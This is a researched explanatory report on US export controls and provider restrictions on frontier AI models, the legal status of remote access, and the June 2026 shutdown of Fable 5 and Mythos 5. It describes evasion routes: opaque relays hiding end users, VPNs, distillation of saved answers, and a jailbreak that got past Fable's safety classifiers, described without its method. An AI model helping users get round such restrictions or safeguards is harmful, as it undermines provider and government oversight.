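# Export controls and access restrictions on frontier AI models, and how Chinese users get around them

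## What does restricting access to an AI model mean?

Governments and companies restrict access to AI models through laws, contract terms and technical blocks that keep certain people from using them. These restrictions apply mostly to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, and mostly affect users in China. OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading American developers, do not sell their models to companies there. The US government requires licences to export the advanced chips that run these models, and in June 2026 it briefly required a licence before foreign nationals could use two of Anthropic's models.

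Chinese users still get access to American models despite restrictions. Ford and Hawkins report in *Microsoft makes big AI inroads in China by selling OpenAI models* that ByteDance, the Beijing company behind the Doubao chatbot, is on track to spend more than $1 billion a year on Microsoft's AI and cloud services, and that it largely uses OpenAI models. Smaller customers go to resellers. How much a restriction can achieve depends a lot on which part of a model it covers.

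### Weights, remote use and chips

A trained AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights, that it learned in training. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the weights and the model's architecture (the design that fixes how the numbers combine) together make up the entire working model. Anyone who has both can run the model on their own machines, modify it and copy it. If anyone can download and run a model's weights, it is called an open-weight model. OpenAI and Anthropic do not release the weights of their strongest models.

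Most people use a model through an app such as ChatGPT or through an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's software send requests to a model on someone else's servers. Each request includes a key, a long password tied to the customer's account, and the company bills by the token, a unit of text that may be a short word or a piece of a longer one. Users receive only the model's answers. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, a user of Anthropic's Fable model never sees its weights, architecture or source code.

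Governments can also restrict access by controlling chips. Training a frontier model and serving it to many customers both take thousands of specialised processors. A company can buy these chips or rent time on them in someone else's data centre, and the difference has turned out to matter a lot.

| | What crosses the border | Who holds it afterwards | Can anyone withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The working model itself, as a file | The recipient, and anyone the recipient copies it to | In practice, no |
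| Remote use | Prompts in one direction, answers in the other | The provider keeps the model; the user keeps the answers | Yes, though not the answers already sent |
| Chips, sold | Hardware | The buyer | Hardly; the seller can only refuse further sales and support |
| Chips, rented | Data and instructions going in, results coming out | The data centre keeps the chips; the customer keeps the results | Yes, though not the results already computed |

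Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, observes that nobody can practically contain an open-weight model's spread once the developer has released it. With a closed model, the weights typically stay on American servers, and foreign users use the model without receiving them.

A provider can end that use quickly but crudely. When the US government ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to keep foreign nationals away from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, the company said it could not block only foreigners at short notice, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). It switched both models off worldwide. A provider cannot switch off a model file that someone else has downloaded. Even after a shutdown, users keep the answers they have received, and enough saved answers can help to train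 a rival model, a practice called distillation.

Chip rental can be cut off like other services, but a company that rents enough computing power can first train its own model in a foreign data centre and take the weights home. US rules were long stricter on sales than on rentals. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that, since November 2023, a licence requirement has covered advanced chips going to subsidiaries of China-headquartered companies, wherever those subsidiaries operate. In June 2026 Congressman Josh Gottheimer was still complaining that adversaries were "simply renting what they can't buy", according to *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026).

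A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts the rental of computing power to Chinese companies. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence for advanced chips if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides large amounts of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. Data centres already doing this have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also deleted the export classification for model weights that the Biden administration had created in January 2025 and the Trump administration had declined to enforce. The control list now has no entry specifically for weights, and they stay in the country in large part because their owners keep them secret.

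### Who makes the rules, and what a breach costs

An export control is a legal restriction. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, administers the Export Administration Regulations, which cover civilian technology with military uses. An exporter who ships without a required licence faces up to 20 years in prison and $1 million in fines per violation, according to BIS's *Penalties* page. Without a criminal case, the agency can impose a penalty of $374,474 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. It can also deny a company its export privileges, which makes it unlawful for anyone else to take part with that company in an export transaction under the regulations.

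Exporters can face large penalties. BIS's annual report for fiscal 2025 mentions a $252 million penalty against Applied Materials, an American maker of chip-manufacturing equipment, for exports to a party on the Entity List, the government's list of restricted foreign buyers. The June 2026 letter to Anthropic also threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026), which describes the letter from a copy that Bloomberg saw. That threat was directed at Anthropic, not at programmers abroad who used Fable.

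Terms of service are a private contract, enforced by the company that wrote them. OpenAI's *Supported countries and territories* includes Taiwan, Singapore and Vietnam, but not mainland China or Hong Kong. Anyone who uses the API from an unlisted place, or offers it to others there, may have their account blocked or suspended. This penalty is milder than prison, but OpenAI can impose it without going to court. OpenAI also checks where users connect from, and its *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories* warns customers from supported countries that they may have trouble logging in while travelling in unsupported ones.

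China also restricts access to foreign AI models. Its 2023 measures on generative AI do not explicitly forbid companies or consumers to use foreign services, according to Open Legal Blog Archive's *Key Takeaways from China's Finalized Generative Artificial Intelligence Measures* (2023). But they let regulators take "technical measures and other necessary measures" against foreign services that fail to comply with Chinese law, so regulators would probably block such a service. GZERO Media's *OpenAI blocks access in China* notes that China had long blocked the ChatGPT app while developers continued to reach the same technology through the API.

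These regimes overlap. In October 2024, Microsoft stopped selling OpenAI models to individuals in mainland China, though companies could keep using them. Microsoft cited local regulatory requirements, according to Feng's *Microsoft closes Azure subscription for individuals to access OpenAI in mainland China*. Yicai Global's *Microsoft to Stop Azure OpenAI Service for Individual Developers in China* reported that Azure was by then the only compliant channel left to mainland users. If Microsoft's explanation is right, individual developers lost their last approved route to OpenAI's models because of Chinese rules, not American ones.

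### One request from Shenzhen

Suppose a freelance programmer in Shenzhen wants an OpenAI model to check some code. OpenAI blocks API traffic from China, and Microsoft will not sell her access as an individual. She therefore pays a relay, a third-party service that forwards customers' requests to a model, usually through the relay's own accounts.

Her software sends the code and a question to the relay's server. The relay can read both, and it also has the network address she connects from and whatever her payment reveals. That makes it the operator best placed to know who she is, though it may have little reason to care. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied 17 undocumented relays, which do not disclose how they obtain access and which the study calls "shadow APIs". Individuals with no transparent identity ran 15 of them, and only one held a valid corporate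 registration. Such sellers typically take payment through personal Alipay or WeChat accounts and often publish no privacy policy, so the programmer probably cannot identify who receives her code.

The relay forwards the programmer's request to a cloud platform using the relay's own key, so the platform's customer is the relay. The platform has the name, company and payment method on the relay's account, the address of the relay's server, the number of tokens used and the text of the request. It doesn't have the programmer's name unless she typed it in the request.

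A know-your-customer check verifies a customer's identity, ownership and intended use. It can establish which company an account belongs to and who owns that company, but it identifies the people using the account through a relay only if the platform makes the relay identify them too. A relay whose business is serving people in blocked countries would be reporting its own breach by doing so. The US government has begun to rely on such checks for hardware. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register on chip exports to China requires the recipient of the chips to screen out unauthorised remote users.

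A platform that doesn't know a user's name can look for other clues. Heavy traffic on unrelated subjects suggests that many users share one account, although a popular app would produce the same pattern. Chinese text proves little, since Taiwan and Singapore are both on OpenAI's list of supported countries. Network addresses sometimes reveal where traffic comes from. The Decoder's *OpenAI to restrict API access for unsupported countries in July* describes a developer who tried to comply after OpenAI warned of traffic from unsupported regions. The developer had several keys for different projects and could not work out which one was responsible. After repeated inquiries, OpenAI's support staff said that the traffic came from China or Hong Kong. The source was apparently one small web application that carried about 5 percent of the total traffic. OpenAI could detect the region but not identify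 the person, and it would have learned less if the traffic had last passed through a server somewhere else.

The request ends in a data centre in the United States, where servers split the text into tokens, run them through the weights and generate a reply. At this stage the operator has an account identifier and the text. Software may scan the text for misuse, and Microsoft uses automated monitoring to help stop customers from building competing products with its models. Scanning the text does little to show who sent it. OpenAI, which made the model, is further removed from the user because Microsoft sets its own policies on selling OpenAI's models in China. Ford and Hawkins do not report what Microsoft tells OpenAI about the buyers.

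The answer returns along the same route, and each operator can cut off only the customer directly in front of it. If the platform closes the relay's account, everyone using that account immediately loses service, whether in Shenzhen or Paris, and buyers bear that risk. The relay may try to open another account. Four of the 17 services that Zhang and colleagues identified had shut down by the time the study was published, but the study does not establish why.

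Microsoft sells only to established companies in China and knows who they are, including ByteDance, which buys from Azure in its own name. People familiar with the process told Ford and Hawkins that Microsoft does not monitor these companies any more closely than other customers. Better identity checks would not stop these sales, which continue because Microsoft is willing to make them.

### From location blocks to government orders

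The early restrictions were based on location. In an undated thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *API geo blocked in particular countries?*, one user reports that an API key failed over a connection through Hong Kong. Another user, who lives there, blames OpenAI rather than either government. But enforcement was inconsistent, and many start-ups in mainland China still built products on the API.

OpenAI began enforcing its existing regional restrictions more strictly in the summer of 2024. From 24 June, Chinese users of the API began receiving emails saying they were in a "region that OpenAI does not currently support", according to Verdict, and that further blocking would start on 9 July. Caixin's *OpenAI Enforces Harsher API Restrictions on Unsupported Countries* (2024) lists North Korea, Iran and Russia among the other countries affected. An OpenAI spokeswoman said only that the company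 was taking "additional steps" to block traffic from unsupported regions, and Bloomberg's *OpenAI Warns it Will Block Access to AI Tools From China* (2024) reported that the reason for them was unclear. Chinese developers had been getting access through virtual private networks, which make a connection appear to come from elsewhere, and by other means. Two Chinese companies, Alibaba and Zhipu, quickly posted notices inviting these developers to switch to their own models.

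The cut-off had a large gap from the first day because it did not apply to Microsoft. OODA Loop noted at the time that Microsoft said nothing had changed for eligible Azure customers in China, and South China Morning Post's *Microsoft maintains AI services in Hong Kong* reported the same assurance for Hong Kong. Customers in both places used models that ran on servers elsewhere.

In September 2025 Anthropic began restricting access based on a company's ownership as well as its location. *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) barred companies under Chinese control from using Anthropic's services wherever they operate, including any company more than 50 percent owned by companies headquartered in unsupported regions.

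The US government intervened directly on 12 June 2026 by sending one company an "is informed" letter, which notifies the recipient that it now needs a licence. The requirement covered Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and applied even to access by foreigners inside the United States (a "deemed export"). Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the government withdrew the requirement on 30 June. The November rule applied to hardware again, and BIS (2026) presented it as a way to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the existing limits on chips.

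## Does US export law cover remote use of a model?

Ordinary remote use of an AI model is probably not an export under US law. But for eighteen days in June 2026, the Commerce Department treated it as one, requiring Anthropic to have a licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The order has ended, but the legal question remains open. If a prompt and its answer can count as an export, Commerce can decide which foreigners use any American model. Otherwise, most of the barriers that Chinese users meet are company policy.

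### The rule that put weights on the control list

The closest thing to a general US control on AI models was the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued in January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. The rule, formally titled *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), was largely about chips, but it also added model weights to the Commerce Control List, the government's catalogue of goods, software and technology that can need an export licence. It gave weights the classification number 4E091, in which the "E" stands for technology, while software entries have a "D".

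The new entry covered the weights of any closed model trained with more than 10^26 computational operations, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. It would take 10,000 processors, each performing a quadrillion operations a second, nearly four months to do that many. BIS chose this threshold because it considered training computation a reasonable proxy for how well a model performs.

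Exporters needed a licence to send such weights anywhere in the world. The archived text in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) has an exception for companies headquartered in approved countries, as long as they kept the weights in facilities that met security standards. The rule also covered weights made abroad if the data centre that produced them ran on chips subject to US controls.

BIS's guidelines for approved foreign data centres let operators offer remote access to models through an API. BIS would prohibit this only if it put equivalent restrictions on computing inside the United States. Operators had to limit how quickly data could leave through any interface with access to the weights. If someone could have extracted the weights within six months, the operator could offer only a narrow, well-defined API. So BIS saw an API as a way to keep the weights away from users.

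Open weights were outside the rule too, because entry 4E091 did not control them and the data-centre guidelines exempted "intentional publication" of weights, data or code. A developer that needed a licence to give its weights to one company in Brazil could therefore post them online for everyone, China included, without a licence. Export law has long exempted published material, partly out of respect for free speech.

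On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with the AI Diffusion Rule, the head of BIS told enforcement officials not to enforce it (Akin Gump (2025), *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*). The rule itself remained in the regulations, so two legal accounts that describe it as rescinded are not quite right. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, says in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that President Trump rescinded it immediately on retaking office, while the Harvard Law Review essay dates the rescission to May 2025.

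Commerce's press release caused some of the confusion because it came out in two versions. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, found that Commerce had "announced" a rescission in one version and only "initiated" one in the other. Commerce told the auditors that the rule would remain in the Code of Federal Regulations until it finished a formal rulemaking. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) concluded in May 2026 that the rule was still legally in effect. The law firm Pillsbury then advised exporters to keep checking their transactions against the rule, even though nobody was enforcing it, because the government has five years to bring a case.

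On 19 November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule, noting that it "has never been enforced". The rescission is in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which is mainly about rented chips. A few of the Diffusion Rule's chip provisions survive, according to Morrison Foerster, but 4E091, the control list entry for model weights, ended after 22 months.

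The entry was therefore still formally law when Commerce wrote to Anthropic in June 2026. The Harvard Law Review essay treats the control list as an unlikely route because the entry had already been rescinded, but according to GAO it had not been. Still, 4E091 would have been little use to Commerce, because officials had spent a year promising not to enforce it and a control on weights doesn't cover customers who use a model without receiving its weights.

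### What Commerce relied on in June

Commerce sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter under Part 744 of the Export Administration Regulations. Exporters normally work out for themselves whether they need a licence, based on what the item is, where it is going, who will get it and how they will use it. With an "is informed" letter, BIS tells one company that it needs a licence, which can include exports that otherwise would not need one. The requirement starts at once and applies only to that company. BIS doesn't have to publish a draft or invite comments, and it had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

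The drawback of this speed is that nobody else knows what the rule is. Anthropic announced the order the day it arrived, but Bloomberg did not publish the letter until four days later. Lawyers who wrote about it in between, including Rozenshtein, had to guess at the order's legal basis.

The letter was lawful only if the regulations cover Fable and Mythos, Commerce had a ground for restricting them, and letting someone use them counts as exporting them. All three conditions are disputable, some more than others.

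Export law covers commodities, software and technology. Mayer Brown points out that Commerce had never before treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The regulations do use the word "models" in defining technology, but that wording dates from at least 1996, long before frontier AI models existed. The statute defines technology as information necessary for developing, producing or using some other item. A drawing of a missile part, for example, is technology because someone needs it to make the part. Commerce did not say which items Fable and Mythos are necessary to develop, produce or use.

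This gap is probably fixable. Nearly everyone who has written about the order accepts that weights can be technology, and Rozenshtein calls them the "cleanest fit" for export controls. If Commerce had said it was controlling the weights, few would have argued, but the control would have covered something Anthropic wasn't giving to its customers.

One of the two grounds Commerce cited for the restriction was section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets it set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. Mythos seems a fair candidate for that description. The government said it was concerned that someone had bypassed the models' safeguards, and that the models could then find unknown software flaws and write working code to exploit them.

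Commerce's other ground, section 744.22 of the regulations, fits less well. It lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Commerce, however, applied it to every foreign national. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported offensive abilities gave BIS a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but finds no precedent for a worldwide requirement on these grounds. The Harvard Law Review essay adds that Commerce did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

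Commerce's position has some practical merit. A Chinese intelligence officer can open an account in Singapore or buy access from a relay, and a provider that can't tell who its users are can't apply a rule limited to China. But section 744.22 is tied to particular countries, and a practical argument doesn't change that. The argument also does little to explain why a Canadian employee of Anthropic in San Francisco, whose identity the company knows, should need a licence.

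### Does a user receive the model?

Both provisions require an export, so good grounds for a control would not have been enough on their own. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, the letter covered both "sending or taking" the models out of the United States and their "release" to foreign nationals. When someone in Toronto uses Fable, the model stays on Anthropic's servers, so it is not sent abroad. Commerce therefore had to rely mainly on the idea of release to treat remote use as an export.

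Under the deemed-export rule in section 734.13(b) of the regulations, someone in the United States who releases technology or source code to a foreign person counts as exporting it to the country where the recipient most recently held citizenship or permanent residency. If an American engineer in California shows controlled chip designs to an Indian colleague on a work visa, the law treats that as an export to India. Lawful permanent residents of the United States don't count as foreign persons, so the engineer could freely show the same designs to a colleague with a green card.

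The rule makes sense for designs, because the colleague can take home what he has learned. It could also make sense for AI companies' foreign staff who handle weights directly, although Rozenshtein warns that applying it to them might shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problems that worried the government. An ordinary user of Fable is in a different position, as BIS had been telling cloud companies since 2009.

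In reply to an enquiry, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) said that renting out computing power over the internet was not an export, because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". The provider therefore had no duty to ask about customers' nationality. Sending customers controlled software, or manuals that weren't public, would still be an export.

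A second opinion from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), "Cloud Computing and Deemed Exports" (11 January 2011), concerned a cloud company's foreign IT administrators, who might see technology that customers had stored. BIS concluded that the company did not need deemed-export licences for them because it was not the exporter of its customers' data (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2013). This opinion helps Anthropic less than the other opinions do, because Fable is Anthropic's own technology.

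The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) is the opinion closest to an AI service. It considered online stores whose customers use a program on the seller's server without downloading it, and found "no export of software" in this arrangement. The finding covered even foreign government users of certain restricted encryption products, so remote use was not an export even when the software was on the control list.

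All three opinions were still on BIS's website when Commerce wrote to Anthropic, and Mayer Brown says the industry relies on them widely. In a November 2026 alert, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, the law firm Wiley likewise says BIS has historically not treated hosting software for foreign users as an export, provided they can't download it and don't receive code, a licence key or controlled technology.

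The opinions don't settle the matter, though, because BIS tied the 2009 opinion to the facts it had been given and warned that different facts could lead to different obligations. Those facts were quite unlike a chatbot, since customers ran programs on their own data and the provider could not see what they were running. The 2014 case was also different, because the user got back a processed version of the data they had sent in, whereas a model can give users information they never had. BIS seems to have anticipated this problem, and Commerce's best argument starts from its 2014 statement that "there may be export of technology in this context" even though there was no export of software.

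BIS revised its definition of release in 2016, which makes the argument harder. The Harvard Law Review essay draws on BIS's explanation that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that "theoretical or potential access" to technology is not one either, because the technology must actually be revealed. Someone could chat with Fable for a year without learning its architecture. The essay calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat such use as a release of the model.

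Software is an even closer comparison. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a computer translates it into object code, which computers can run but people can hardly read. BIS's deemed-export rule covers source code but expressly excludes object code, even though a determined engineer can sometimes reconstruct something like the source from it. If giving a foreign colleague a whole program as object code is not a deemed export, it is hard to see how letting her type questions into a model could be.

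Someone could extend the essay's comparison by arguing that weights are more like object code than source code, because they are an unreadable file that a computer runs. On that view, even showing them to a foreign employee in California wouldn't be a deemed export. The "E" in 4E091 ruled out this argument by classifying weights as technology, but that entry no longer exists, and no other entry in the regulations does the same. According to the essay, access to weights is still probably a release of technology, and a cautious company would assume so too.

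Anthropic also has what the essay calls a "plausible out" in section 734.7, which excludes widely disseminated software from the regulations. The argument is strong for open weights. It is weaker for Fable, at least if the controlled item is the model, because anybody could buy access but Anthropic deliberately kept copies inside the company. It is weaker still for Mythos, which had fewer users. The exclusion fits Fable's answers better, to the extent that they repeat public information.

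A court might have resolved some of this. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a company that used Fable and has employees in Canada, asked a federal court in Washington to strike down the order, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its statutory powers. After Commerce lifted the controls, the court had much less reason to decide the question.

### The best case for control

Distillation, the training of a rival model on a model's saved answers, is the strongest reason to doubt the distinction between using a model and receiving it. Anthropic has often warned that DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories extract its models' capabilities this way. If the warnings are right, an API can pass on a good part of what makes a model valuable without transferring any weights. A lawyer for the Commerce Department could fairly ask why export law should cover the transfer of weights but not of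 capabilities.

*Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions a report that officials acted partly because a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might copy it. The report had a single source, and Anthropic says the government never raised the issue.

The legal reply is the same as for object code, where BIS has not treated the possibility of laborious extraction as a release. The practical reply is that distillation takes an enormous number of answers. The risk of it might justify limits on bulk use, or on customers who appear to be training a model, but it doesn't justify treating ten questions from a Canadian paralegal as a transfer of Fable to Canada.

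Rozenshtein has a better theory, that some answers may themselves be controlled technology. The regulations already cover certain equipment and software for carrying out cyberattacks. If a model's answer contains information that someone needs to develop or use such a tool, that text arguably meets the definition of technology. The answer has also clearly been released, because the user received it.

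This theory seems right for individual answers. An American engineer would need a licence to email a foreign client unpublished instructions for building a controlled weapon, and it would be strange if she could avoid that by having a model write the email. The theory also fits the 2014 opinion, in which BIS accepted that technology might cross the border even when software did not.

That argument is not enough to justify the June order, however. The letter imposed controls on "Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Model and Claude Fable 5 Model" and did not specify any outputs or the items they might help to build. The Harvard Law Review essay adds that the dangerous answers didn't exist yet on the day of the order, so Commerce was at most restricting potential access to them, which BIS had said was not a release. Most of what people ask a model for has nothing to do with controlled items, and much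 of the rest is in textbooks.

Rozenshtein doesn't claim otherwise. He thinks a ban on all foreign access would have to be justified as prevention, on the grounds that the filters for dangerous answers don't work well enough and the only safe course is to block everyone abroad. The two sides disagreed about whether Fable's filters were that weak, which is a question of fact. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the method for bypassing the safeguards made a cyber weapon operable. Anthropic said the method had turned up a handful of minor vulnerabilities that the government already knew about and other public models could also find.

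Hoefer thinks this dispute reflects a choice between two policies. A government could restrict only models that give an adversary something new, or it could restrict any model with a sensitive ability, regardless of what other models are available. Anthropic's defence relies on the narrower approach. The argument for the broader one is that nobody can take back an ability once it has spread, so a government that waits for proof may act too late. Hoefer also suspects that officials will gradually adopt the broader approach because it's easier to administer. Under the narrower one, they would have to know what every other model in the world can do to show that a model adds something new.

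Section 744.6 of the regulations covers services directly, and it would have been a more natural way to address some of these worries. It requires Americans to get a licence to provide services that they know will help with certain weapons programmes. BIS said in 2009 that this applies to cloud computing even though cloud computing isn't an export. According to Akin Gump's summary of the AI guidance BIS issued in May 2025, an American may need a licence to provide any support that may assist in training a model for a company headquartered in China, if the American knows the model will serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence.

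Section 744.6 could be quite powerful against distillation. If Anthropic knew that a customer was collecting answers to train a model for Chinese military intelligence, it might need a licence to keep serving that customer, and this requirement would not depend on treating the customer as having received Fable. "Knowledge" in these rules includes awareness of a high probability, so a provider can't avoid the requirement by ignoring strong evidence. But the section depends on what the provider knows about a particular use, and a relay that hides its customers also hides how they use the model. Knowledge about one customer also wouldn't justify a ban on all foreigners.

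Sanctions law is another possible basis. The Treasury Department already prohibits some cloud-based services to Russia under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which covers transactions as well as exports. But the act's Berman Amendment bars the government from using it to restrict "informational materials". A model's answers look a lot like informational materials, and Legion LegalTech raised this in its lawsuit. The Harvard Law Review essay concludes that no single regime squarely supports what Commerce did, and calls the order's legal backing "novel and uncertain". The published arguments suggest that the backing for the part of the order that dealt with ordinary users may be even weaker.

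### What the Remote Access Security Act would change

The Remote Access Security Act would give Commerce the power it claimed in June. The bill would amend the Export Control Reform Act to let BIS regulate remote access to items covered by the export regulations. The House passed it in January 2026, and it was still pending in Congress on 30 June, when Mayer Brown wrote about it.

Mayer Brown reads the bill as a sign that BIS lacks this power today, and Rozenshtein says the House felt it necessary to pass the bill because export controls have not traditionally covered foreign use of American online software. This is decent evidence of how people in Washington understood the law five months before the order, but it isn't proof. Legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove a doubt, and a vote in one chamber doesn't change what a 2018 statute means. The three advisory opinions are better evidence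 because in them BIS explained how it read its own rules.

BIS's actions since June also suggest that it has not adopted the broader theory. Its November rule on rented chips still applies the licence requirement to exports of the hardware, and does not treat remote use of a chip as an export. The Wiley alert says the rule narrows the old position on cloud services but does not, on its face, entirely overturn it.

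The bill would let BIS regulate remote access to items under its jurisdiction, but BIS would still have to decide which models to restrict, for whom and at what level of ability. It currently has no list entry to which it could attach such a rule. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could create one in 0Y521, a holding category for items it has not yet classified, once it has identified the technical features that concern it. Other developers would then at least know what was restricted. Hoefer similarly complains that, although the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already tests frontier models before release, there is no published standard for which results lead to which restrictions.

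With 4E091 deleted, a developer could probably sell a model's weights to an ordinary private company in China, unless another entry covers that model. Items subject to the export regulations but not covered by a specific entry generally fall into a residual category called EAR99, and exporters can send these to most buyers without a licence. No American frontier developer seems likely to try such a sale, and BIS could stop one overnight with another "is informed" letter. The table applies the law as of early December 2026 to ordinary private users who are not under sanctions.

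| | Is it an export? | Does it need a licence? | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloading closed weights from abroad, with the developer's consent | Yes. The working model leaves the United States. | Probably not for most buyers, now that 4E091 is gone. The developer may need one for embargoed countries, listed buyers, or known weapons or military-intelligence uses. | A new list entry, or an "is informed" letter to the developer |
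| Downloading open weights | Published material is outside the export regulations. | No | Conditions on sharing the file, which might mean that it doesn't count as published |
| Using a model through an API from abroad | Probably not. The user receives answers and no part of the model. | Generally no. The provider may need one if it knows that the service will support certain weapons or military-intelligence work. | The Remote Access Security Act, a court that accepts Commerce's June theory, or an answer that itself contains controlled technology |
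| Using a model through an API as a foreign national in the United States | Probably not a deemed export, since the provider releases neither source code nor the technology behind the model. | Generally no, with the same exception for known uses | The same developments as for use from abroad. An answer containing controlled technology could be a deemed export to the user's home country. |

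## What happened when the US restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5?

The US Commerce Department's order targeted foreign nationals, but Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every customer, including Americans, within five hours of receiving it on 12 June 2026. The public didn't get Fable 5 back until 1 July. Chinese companies already had no official access to the models, because Anthropic refused to serve them.

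### A voluntary framework and a launch

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an executive order meant to keep the government's role in AI releases voluntary. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency would use the results to decide which models were "covered frontier models". Agencies also had to design a voluntary framework through which developers could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners got it. Participating developers would work with officials to choose those partners.

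Trump's order also says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence to release one. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) reports that David Sacks secured this clause. But the clause only stops officials from using that section to create a licensing system. Commerce issued the June letter under export law, which the clause doesn't affect, so the letter was compatible with the order's wording, though hard to reconcile with its spirit.

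Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, a week into the framework's 60 days. The two share an underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and went on general sale. Mythos had fewer, and only a few organisations could use it, through Project Glasswing, a programme that gives them the model to find and fix software flaws.

The launch can't have surprised the government. Anthropic says it had worked with officials to test Fable's safeguards in the preceding weeks, and in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) it says the government explicitly approved the release. Officials see the launch as a test that Anthropic failed. Several unnamed sources in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* say the government had made clear that this would be the first test case for the executive order. Both accounts could be true, since nobody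 had yet settled what approval under the framework would involve.

### From a phone call to a shutdown

On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Amazon's researchers had found a jailbreak, a technique for getting past a model's safeguards, that worked on Fable. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

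Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 1 p.m. Washington time, according to an Anthropic source, the government gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models, citing an unspecified "national security threat". Anthropic didn't comply. The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable.

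Nearly everything known about the phone calls comes from anonymous sources on both sides. The letter is much better documented. Anthropic announced it that night in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and a US official confirmed that Commerce had sent it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

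### Why Americans lost access too

Anthropic already refused customers by location and ownership, but nationality is harder to check. A network address can suggest that a customer is in Ohio, but it doesn't show whether she is an American citizen or a Canadian on a work visa. Business accounts are harder still, because half the programmers at an American company could be foreign nationals.

The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it "had no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". The company could presumably have built a system to check passports in a few months. Without one, and with penalties for mistakes, the only safe way to keep out every foreigner was to block all users.

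The order also applied to Anthropic's foreign employees, many of whom needed the models for their work. It cut off the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models. The institute had to stop its safety evaluation of these two partway through, even though worries about their safety had prompted the order, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

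Anyone in China who had been using Fable through a relay would have lost access along with everyone else. A worldwide shutdown is probably the only restriction resellers can't get around, because it leaves them no access to resell.

### How serious was the jailbreak?

Fable's safeguards include classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block those that appear to involve harmful hacking. Anthropic deliberately built in what it calls a safety margin, so the classifiers also block many requests that are probably harmless. Someone can therefore trick Fable into answering a question the classifiers should have blocked and still get nothing dangerous.

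According to Anthropic, Amazon's researchers had only got into the margin. Fable had identified a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, written code demonstrating how to exploit the flaw. When Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models, several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Beijing company Moonshot. Every model Anthropic tested could produce the exploit code, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small models. If these results are right, a hacker in China who lost access to Fable could have used Kimi to get everything in Amazon's report.

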